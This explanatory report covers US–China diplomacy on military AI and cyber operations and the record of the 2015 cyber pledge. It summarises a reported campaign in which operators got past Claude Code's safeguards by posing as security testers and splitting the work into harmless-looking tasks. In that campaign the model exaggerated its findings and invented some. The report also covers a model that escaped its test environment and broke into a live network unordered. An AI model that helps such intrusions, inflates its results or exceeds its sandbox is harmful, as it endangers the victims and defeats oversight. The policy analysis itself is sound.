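# US–China talks on military AI: proposed agreements on cyber conflict and the limits of disclosure

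## What are the two countries trying to limit, and what does AI change?

The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and their officials have met occasionally since the Biden administration to discuss the dangers of AI. The dangers involve both nuclear weapons and computer networks. Each government accuses the other of breaking into its systems, and AI models can now do much of the work this requires.

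Before President Trump's 2026 trip to Beijing, Axios reported in *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* that the US and China each had an interest in preventing the other from using AI tools against it and in keeping AI systems from getting out of control. US officials said at the time only that they wanted to start a conversation and see whether to open a channel on AI. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, was more specific in a September 2026 interview, WYSO's *Defining global leadership in AI at Trump-Xi summit*. She said Trump should tell Xi Jinping that disruptive intrusions into civilian infrastructure cross a red line.

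"Disruptive" is the word that causes the trouble. Many intrusions disrupt nothing, and the victim often cannot tell which of them are going to.

### One intrusion, three purposes

A cyber operation is any action through computer networks against another party's systems. Espionage copies information. Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping hidden access to a system so the intruder can disrupt it later. A cyberattack disrupts, damages or destroys systems or data. Herbert Lin, a computer scientist who writes on cyber conflict, distinguishes attacks from espionage by the intruder's goal. An attacker wants the victim's computers to become unavailable or untrustworthy, while a spy interferes as little as possible while still getting the information out.

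In a hypothetical break-in at a water company, an intruder gets into the office network through a flaw in the device that lets engineers log in from home. There the intruder finds a stored password and uses it to get into the computers that run the pumps. The intruder maps how the systems connect, then creates an extra user account in case the company fixes the original flaw. The water supply is still unaffected. If the intruder now copies the engineering drawings and leaves, the intrusion is espionage; if the intruder keeps the account and waits, it is pre-positioning; and if the intruder later stops the pumps, it is a cyberattack.

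According to the US National Academies, cyber spying and cyberattacks differ only in the payload, meaning the code or command that carries out the spying or the attack. Both also need a vulnerability and access to it.

When the company finds the extra account, it has no foolproof way to tell whether the intruder is gathering intelligence or preparing an attack, according to *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020), which studied this problem for a crisis between the United States and China. The target can be a hint, because someone preparing an attack is more likely to go after industrial controls than someone gathering intelligence. But an intruder can change purpose without leaving a trace. Some evidence suggests that the hackers behind Ukraine's 2015 blackout began by spying and only later decided to turn off the power.

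Powerful attacks also take long preparation inside the target. Stuxnet, the code that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, followed months if not years of reconnaissance and would have been useless against North Korea's centrifuges. Attacks that only flood a website with traffic don't need this preparation, but they do little damage. A state that wants to be able to launch a serious cyberattack in wartime therefore has to break in during peacetime, because starting after a crisis begins is almost certainly too late.

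American officials believe China is doing this. Neuberger says China has pre-positioned itself in power, pipeline and water systems in the United States and in countries such as Japan and the Philippines. Volt Typhoon is the best-known name for such activity. China also makes accusations, including that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which runs much American electronic espionage, attacked China's national time service.

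### The flaws and the targets

An intruder's most valuable way in is a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not know about and for which no fix exists. Even a victim who installs every update is vulnerable to it. Once the maker learns of the flaw and issues a patch, the danger shrinks, but it remains until users install the patch.

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society depends on, such as power, water, hospitals, finance and communications. In the United States, much of it is old and privately owned. Neuberger points to thousands of separate water and electricity systems, many 30 to 50 years old, whose owners until recently did not have to meet any cybersecurity standard.

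The most dangerous target is nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems by which leaders receive warning of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. They include satellites, radars and communication networks. Each country has a strong temptation to spy on the other's systems, because they could reveal whether it is preparing to launch. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021) explains that this is risky because officials who find an intruder in such a network cannot know whether it is there to spy or to disable the network. If they assume the worst, they may feel pressure to strike before they lose the ability to do so.

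Chinese strategists worry that the United States could use cyber operations to help destroy China's smaller nuclear force before China could use it. American strategists worry that China might use cyber operations to cancel out the US nuclear advantage. Parts of both countries' nuclear command systems also serve conventional forces, as Defense One's *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (2021) explains, so an operation meant for a conventional war could look like the start of a nuclear one. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar, adds that a state could make the same mistake if malicious code spread into its nuclear systems by accident, or if it blamed its rival for someone else's operation.

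Buchanan and Cunningham report that studies using historical data, surveys and simulations found little link between cyberattacks and escalation. Some scholars even think that bloodless, secret operations give leaders a way to avoid something worse. But this evidence comes from situations milder than a military crisis between the United States and China. At the time of writing, the two countries had not been through one since both built offensive cyber forces in the mid-2000s, and Buchanan and Cunningham concluded that nobody could dismiss the risk.

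### From expert talks to treaties

Governments have several instruments for reducing such risks, and they differ greatly in how much they bind anyone.

The weakest is Track II dialogue, organised talks between unofficial experts from two countries that may inform governments. The NC3 paper by Perkovich and colleagues came out of a dialogue between the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. The two institutes began work in 2017, held meetings in both countries and more than ten online seminars, and consulted current and former officials. They used only public information, which let them discuss matters that officials on both sides keep classified. Such a paper commits nobody to anything, and Jiang (2025), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, says that the NC3 paper's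 points did not enter US–China policy.

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step between governments, such as notifying each other or exchanging information, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Neuberger's suggested hotline for AI-enabled incidents is one example. It would let each side ask the other what is happening without giving up any of its tools.

A political pledge is a public statement by leaders of what their country will or will not do. No court can enforce it, and the consequences of breaking it are political. The US and Chinese leaders have already made one such pledge, to keep nuclear weapons under human control. The two countries have no shared definition of human control, and Jiang wants them to discuss what each means by it. A no-cyber-war pledge could take the same form, with states promising not to carry out cyberattacks on each other, either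 at all or on named targets.

A treaty is the strongest instrument, since it binds states in international law. It is also the slowest, because in the United States it normally needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Neuberger expects neither country to sign a broad treaty that freezes technological development. Jiang, an academic at Fudan University in Shanghai, proposes a narrow treaty against unmanned craft that carry nuclear weapons, but only after the two countries have agreed to keep such craft out of disputed areas.

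Moving up this scale is hard partly because the two governments disagree about where to begin. According to Perkovich and colleagues, Chinese officials believe the two sides must build trust before they can settle concrete disputes, while US officials think concrete acts, often of self-restraint, build trust.

### Operations that AI agents largely run

An intrusion like the one at the water company used to need skilled people at every step. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a report by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes a campaign that needed far fewer. In mid-September 2025 the company detected intruders using its coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins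 and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

The human operators chose the targets. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Groups of AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps on their own, then scanned networks, found flaws, wrote the code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reading the results and approving the break-in.

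People approved the move from scanning to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take. A rule requiring humans to authorise attacks would therefore have been easy to satisfy, at a few minutes per decision.

Several facts limit what the case shows. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic could see only the use of its own model, and it does not give its evidence for who carried out the operation or on whose orders. It calls the campaign a cyberattack but describes espionage. Whether it was only espionage is also unclear, because the intruders apparently passed lasting access to other teams, and Anthropic does not say what those teams wanted it for.

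### Finding flaws faster

Five months after that report, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs on that system cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Engineers with no security training asked the model overnight for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a working exploit by morning.

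The model gained this skill through general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this, so other developers could expect their models to gain the skill too.

Anthropic decided against a general release of the model. Instead, through *Project Glasswing*, a programme for securing important software, it gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations, with up to $100 million in usage credits. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that they were most worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete, working attacks.

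Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and the evidence of a leap is much stronger for exploitation. Epoch AI's outside review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead on the same index.

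Epoch AI was unsure whether Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed in May was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline, but those organisations were also spending far more on looking for them. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, flatly denies that the model finds flaws better than others do. Epoch AI's findings are consistent with his view on finding flaws, but they don't support the idea that the claims about the model were all publicity.

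A laboratory test is also easier than an attack on a real network. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours, and no earlier model had completed it. However, nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. Anthropic released a modestly stronger successor, Mythos 5, in June.

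### The same tools in defenders' hands

Tools that help intruders find software flaws can also help owners find them first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by late May, the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

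Fixing flaws is slower than finding them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies who maintain open-source software, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Schneier finds the low number suspicious and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. Anthropic answers that most of the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws remained, that its count probably missed some patches, and that maintainers are overloaded.

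Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead in the long run because they can fix code before releasing it. Neuberger agrees, because AI can watch a whole power network for odd behaviour, which human staff never could. But a patch is of little use to a water company that cannot install it on decades-old equipment, and attackers may have the advantage between the discovery of a flaw and its repair.

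### Governments as users

Both governments are interested in these tools as well as afraid of them. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. It was unclear how the NSA was using the model. The Financial Times later reported, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, that the agency was using it for offensive operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers on site, and that it could be used to break into networks in China or Iran.

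These are press reports, and neither government has published a list of what it does with such models, though some of the American interest is on the record. Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon official for cyber policy, said in May that models like Mythos would change warfare fundamentally (MeriTalk, *Federal Officials*). In August a top NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Defensive agencies want the tools too. CISA, the civilian agency that helps protect American networks, reportedly obtained full access to Mythos Preview in June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*).

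Most of the public evidence about the Chinese side comes from American companies. Anthropic's report is one example. Another is Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which mentions reports that suspected Chinese actors used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country in August. Booz Allen is a US defence contractor with an interest in the market.

Booz Allen also describes the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which an AI model found new flaws, got out of its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network without anyone ordering it to. If that network had belonged to a Chinese ministry, its staff would have found an American model inside and had no obvious way to tell whether the intrusion was an accident or an operation. A pledge between governments covers what they order, but an accidental intrusion like this one could still look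 like a violation.

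## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

The United States and China have agreed on one principle about nuclear weapons, announced in 2024. In 2026 they decided to hold regular talks on AI and to open a line for reporting AI incidents. In November 2026 an American official also described an agreement on human involvement in military decisions, but neither government has put it in writing. The two governments have not promised in any of their AI agreements to refrain from cyberattacks on each other.

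Most of the record consists of separate accounts by the two governments. After a summit, the White House usually publishes a fact sheet, while the Chinese foreign ministry or the state news agency Xinhua publishes a list or summary. If a point appears in both in nearly the same words, officials probably negotiated it. A point that appears in only one could be a real agreement that the other side prefers not to publicize, or one government's interpretation of a conversation.

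### Geneva, May 2024

The first official meeting on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) carries the Chinese foreign ministry's account. Yang Tao, the head of the ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the US president. China also sent officials responsible for science, economic planning, industry and internet regulation, and the United States also sent Commerce Department officials. The account lists no defence ministry for either side.

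Each delegation presented its view of the risks and described what its government was doing about them. The Chinese side argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The ministry reported no new commitment. Official talks did not resume until 2026.

### The nuclear principle of November 2024

Six months after Geneva, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and endorsed the principle that humans must stay in control of the use of nuclear weapons.

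The principle doesn't cover much of what AI can do inside a nuclear command system before anyone decides to launch, such as sorting satellite images or estimating whether an object on a radar screen is a missile. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026), a fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in these systems unrealistic. He would rather have the two countries go through nuclear systems and conflict scenarios step by step and work out which uses of AI are dangerous at each step. He expects this to be difficult because neither side wants to reveal much about its nuclear forces and neither has a good way to verify what the other tells it.

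The principle also does not restrict cyber intrusions. Either country could hack into the other's early-warning network without violating it, as long as a person still decided whether to launch.

### How unofficial experts prepared the principle

American and Chinese experts had discussed human control of nuclear launches before the presidents endorsed it. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. The two teams met in third countries, and online during the pandemic.

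Several participants described the dialogue's origins at a January 2025 webinar, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, recalled the alarm after the program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go. People in both capitals were talking about an arms race, but the two governments had hardly any channel for discussing it. Meserole and his colleagues started with two countries because they thought that rules against the spread of nuclear weapons had begun between the two superpowers before other countries adopted them. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, said that Brookings approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister at a conference in July 2019. The experts held their first round of talks that October.

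They discussed how AI systems identify targets, whether such systems can comply with international law, and what data militaries should train them on. Early on they found they had no shared definitions of basic terms, so they wrote a glossary and published it in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who joined the terminology group in 2023, said the group repeatedly had to consider which risks were new. Some were familiar cybersecurity problems that AI made worse.

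It is hard to establish how much these meetings contributed to the 2024 principle. Colin Kahl, who leads the American delegation and was Biden's under secretary of defense for policy, said the experts found they agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that the presidents later endorsed the same principle. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation pays for the dialogue, went further and credited the glossary with the result. Kahl's account is easier to believe, but it shows only that the experts agreed before the presidents did. Both presidents might well have accepted the principle without the meetings, since few leaders would want to give a machine control of nuclear launches. The experts may have helped most by showing each government in advance that the other side could accept it.

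Xiao thought the dialogue had achieved its original aim of building understanding among the experts, but said tension between the two countries had limited its progress.

### Both countries stay out of a wider declaration

On 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed a declaration of 20 principles. The United States and China did not, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

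The signatories affirmed that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command. They also supported risk assessments, thorough testing and operator training. They would share information about how they oversee military AI only "where consistent with national security", and none of this was legally binding.

This was a step back for the United States, which in Seoul in 2024 had been one of about 60 countries to endorse a more modest "blueprint for action". China had declined to endorse it. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. Several delegates also blamed strained relations between the United States and its European allies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible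 limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not.

### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and met Xi in Busan, South Korea, that autumn. Sun recounts that after the meeting, both sides said they would continue to cooperate on AI where it benefited both. They didn't announce any talks.

A few days after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, told reporters that Trump and Xi had discussed AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers Iran, North Korea, 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths, but does not mention AI or cyber operations. American confirmation came gradually. In July, Reuters reported plans for an official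 dialogue, the first under Trump, as Asia Times (2026) noted.

### The New York talks

On Sunday, 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours at JPMorgan Chase's Manhattan headquarters to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington later that week. The next day, Bessent announced that they had "formalized" the AI talks and would meet again in Shenzhen, China, in two months. Bessent also wanted an "incident line" to keep the two governments in constant contact, especially when something went wrong.

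According to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, Bessent said the two sides would next work out shared protocols for AI agents that nobody can control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors, such as criminal gangs and terrorist groups. He did not propose protocols for the American and Chinese governments' own operations against each other's networks.

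Diplomats and security officials had led the talks in Geneva, but in New York AI was one item in the eighth round of trade consultations, alongside tariffs and investment. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman called the New York talks the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Treasury secretary therefore led the American side on a subject that includes military risk, and he later became the main public source for what the presidents had agreed about AI.

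### Washington, September 2026

Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages that the two governments published afterwards, which match almost word for word. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released its list as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The Chinese wording is in Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* ("China and the United States reached an eight-point consensus", 2026).

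| | White House fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Memorandum on military crisis communications | Absent | The two militaries agreed to sign it soon |

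The dialogue and the channel are the firmest results of 2026, because both governments publicly committed to them. But agreeing to "exchange views" doesn't oblige either government to change anything, and neither text defines an AI incident or names the office that would answer a call.

The names differ because Trump's administration has called artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, since September. Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House announced that Xi had agreed to use the new term, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "artificial intelligence". The name itself matters little, but the White House claimed more than Beijing would confirm, which gives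 some indication of how reliable one side's account of a private conversation can be.

Trump also saw limits to the cooperation, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He said his country led China by at least a year and that the leading country has no reason to open up its work to the other side. Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" and repeated that the UN should have the central role (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

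### The military memorandum

After listing its eight points, the Chinese foreign ministry added that the two militaries had agreed to sign, as soon as possible, a memorandum of understanding on strengthening crisis communication and prevention.

The White House left the planned memorandum between the two militaries out of its results. In late September, neither the Pentagon nor the US Indo-Pacific Command had publicly confirmed it, according to UDN's *中美軍方將速簽備忘錄 溝通預防危機*, a Taiwanese report that relays the South China Morning Post. China did not explain whether the memorandum would create a new hotline, set rules for using the existing ones, or define which incidents should lead to a call. The report adds that earlier military contacts broke down during political disputes, and that the two sides have not always managed to talk through official channels in time during a crisis.

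The two militaries kept meeting. Their working group on crisis communication and prevention held its fourth session in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Chinese defence ministry said the two sides discussed in depth how to carry out what the presidents had agreed and how to avoid miscalculation. Later that month, naval officers spent three days in Shanghai reviewing the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) covers both meetings and does not mention a signed memorandum, AI or computer networks. The militaries' most regular contacts therefore deal with collisions and close passes at sea and in the air, where each side can at least see the other's ships and planes.

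### What was supposed to happen in Shenzhen

Both governments had scheduled the next AI exchange for November, and Bessent had said it would take place in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue would help prevent misunderstandings "between our two systems".

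Some of this resembles what the Track II experts had recommended. In June, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had completed 14 rounds. Xiao's chapter called for better communication about major AI incidents and for joint discussions on evaluation and safety testing. Both ideas were in the official plans by November. She had also proposed exploring confidence-building measures for military AI and "cyber stability", but Bessent's plans for Shenzhen included no comparable measures on cyber operations between the two states.

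It is unclear whether the session took place. Xinhua, NPR and Reuters covered the presidents' meeting on 19 November, but their reports do not mention a session of the AI dialogue or an exchange of testing practices. Officials may have met without announcing it, or Bessent and his counterparts may have treated the summit itself as the exchange. The governments have not published a joint text on AI from Shenzhen.

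### What the two sides reported from Shenzhen

According to a Xinhua report carried by Global Times (2026), Xi called on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination, guard against the safety risks of AI, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This was Xi's own appeal, which Xinhua did not describe as an agreement, and it concerned AI in general and did not mention weapons or military decisions. The two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability. When Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on Chinese politics, reviewed the meeting, the United States had not yet issued a statement and nobody had explained what the plan would contain.

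Trump gave the American version the following day, telling reporters at the White House that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails", because super intelligence might be "too super". In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

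Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the scope of the agreement in different ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", but in the same sentence he said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

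These would be very different commitments. If a person had to take part in every military decision, a ship's computer could not shoot down an incoming missile on its own, and a military's AI agents could not choose by themselves which stolen password to try next. A rule about major operations would probably allow both. It would also leave each government to decide whether hacking into a water company's pumps counts as major, or only stopping them does. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions humans must make.

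Bessent had just returned from the talks, so his account deserves some weight, but it is an oral description by one side. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. Xinhua's sentence about human control is compatible with it but doesn't confirm it. If the agreement is real, it would extend the 2024 principle well beyond nuclear weapons. Sun had suggested extending the principle to other strategic systems in May, but thought unofficial experts should first work out the scope.

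Trump and Xi were able to produce a joint text in Shenzhen when they wanted one, but it did not address AI or cyber operations. On the day of their meeting, they also met Russian President Vladimir Putin, and the three issued a four-point declaration. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Sinocism compared the American and Chinese versions and found only one difference, in the translation of Xi's title.

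### Miami, and the missing promise

Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects them to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce there. Neither government has announced plans for an AI agreement at the summit, though the two sides still have to write the guardrails, the action plan and the rules for the incident channel.

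Washington and Beijing have agreed to almost nothing on cyberattacks. In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets through computer networks for commercial gain, but that covers only one kind of espionage. The 2024 and 2026 texts do not limit cyberattacks or pre-positioning. In the CNBC interview in which he described the agreement on human involvement, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If American officials found Chinese hackers inside a power grid, they could raise it through the incident channel, provided that the channel was working and AI was involved, but the hackers would not have broken any of the AI agreements.

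## Have earlier pledges against cyberattacks held?

Between May and September 2015, China signed a cyber agreement with Russia, joined UN experts in recommending rules for all states, and reached the agreement with the United States on trade secrets. The US agreement is the best test of such promises because a security company counted Chinese intrusions before and after it. The count fell steeply, but the decline began more than a year before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

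### The promise that officials first discussed

A few days before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2015, Sanger (2015), in *US and China seek arms deal for cyberspace*, reported for the New York Times that the two countries were negotiating a different agreement. Officials involved in the talks said each country would commit not to be the first to use cyberweapons to cripple the other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. That could have protected power stations, banks, mobile phone networks and hospitals. Members of the Obama administration compared the effort to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but not underground.

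Such a promise would not have covered espionage. Intruders had recently stolen 22 million personnel security files from a US government office, and American officials had traced the theft to China. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the theft was intelligence collection, which the United States also does, rather than an "attack". It was also unclear whether the promise would have covered the 2014 cyberattack on Sony Pictures, which ruined about 70 percent of the company's computer systems, because most definitions of critical infrastructure exclude film studios.

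On 25 September the presidents announced an agreement that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. The White House and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in its *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), published the pledge in the same words except for the order of the countries' names, so officials had almost certainly negotiated the text.

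The pledge does not mention disruption. The two sides addressed critical infrastructure only indirectly, when they "welcomed" a UN report that includes a norm against damaging it. A senior official had told Sanger to expect a "generic embrace" of that kind.

### Why the narrower promise was possible

The United States gave up very little in the pledge on trade secrets, because by its own account only China would have to change its behaviour. Washington had always maintained that it spied for national security and not to help American companies, even after documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed the NSA trying to get into the systems of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

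A promise about infrastructure would have limited both militaries. The United States was spending billions of dollars on new cyberweapons and had already used one, Stuxnet, against Iran. Sanger explains that American military hackers would have worried about any rule against pre-positioning in peacetime, a practice China was also following throughout American networks. Robert Knake, who had worked in the White House cybersecurity office, advised people to look for any rule that barred "preparing the battlefield". Joseph Nye, a Harvard scholar of American power, thought a no-first-use promise could produce some restraint but questioned its value if nobody could verify it.

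China was under immediate pressure. Obama said on 16 September that the theft of trade secrets was "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. News reports that summer suggested he was ready to impose sanctions on Chinese state-owned companies and senior officials. *A New Old Threat*, Segal and Laskai's brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest officials, to negotiate because sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington.

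Beijing had earlier called the American complaints hypocritical, but now it accepted the distinction between commercial and other spying, and it reached similar agreements with Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The wording was loose enough, Segal and Laskai point out, that a government could defend theft from an arms manufacturer, or from a company whose products have both civilian and military uses, as a matter of national security.

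### Counting the intrusions

The most detailed evidence on compliance is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), published nine months after the summit. FireEye, an American security company, reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. Its evidence came from investigating break-ins, monitoring customers' networks and running its detection products. It counted a compromise only when a group had entered a victim's network from outside.

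FireEye found 262 compromises, 182 in American organisations' networks and 80 elsewhere. SecurityWeek takes this total to cover the whole period from early 2013. According to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), the monthly figure fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. FireEye's graph shows "active" compromises, so it probably counts a long intrusion in every month that it lasted, which would explain how a single month could have more than 70 when the total was 262.

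American security executives and government advisers took the fall as a sign that China was keeping its pledge, according to *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters story in Fortune. FireEye's own analysts were more cautious, dating the start of the decline to mid-2014 and treating the agreement as one event in a longer change. They also noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit, which they thought China might have arranged to avoid bad publicity.

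The count also includes spying on governments, which the pledge allows, and covers only the part of the world's networks that FireEye could see. Laura Galante, FireEye's head of threat intelligence, said in Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) that it was hard to know whether intruders worked for a state and whether their motives were economic, political or military. She was more confident that the volume of stolen data had fallen.

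The pledge prohibits theft only when the purpose is commercial, and FireEye's individual cases show how hard that is to judge. Between the summit and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One collected files on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to steal them. Such software is useful both to an air force and to a company that sells aircraft. Another group prepared to take files from a European consulting firm about technology used in US military projects. In the spring of 2016, three groups entered four companies involved in making semiconductors, but FireEye saw no theft there. FireEye concluded that it could not say for certain which kind of espionage it was without seeing who finally used such data.

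### Why the numbers fell

Observers have credited American pressure, Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese state and better concealment. The order of events helps to separate the first two.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2013 | Xi sets out his campaign against corruption |
| February 2014 | Xi takes charge of a new leading group on internet security |
| May 2014 | The United States indicts five Chinese military officers for commercial espionage |
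| Mid-2014 | FireEye's count begins to fall |
| April 2015 | Obama authorises sanctions for serious hacking |
| August–September 2015 | News reports describe planned sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals |
| 25 September 2015 | Obama and Xi announce their agreement |
| December 2015 | China moves military cyber operations into a new Strategic Support Force |

The threat of sanctions probably explains why China signed, but it came a year too late to have started the decline. The indictment of the five officers fits the dates much better. It was the first time the United States had charged foreign government personnel with this kind of spying, and FireEye thought Beijing had probably taken it more seriously than American sceptics did. FireEye also credited the public exposure of Chinese hackers, which is plausible, though much of that exposure came from its own 2013 report on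 a Chinese military unit.

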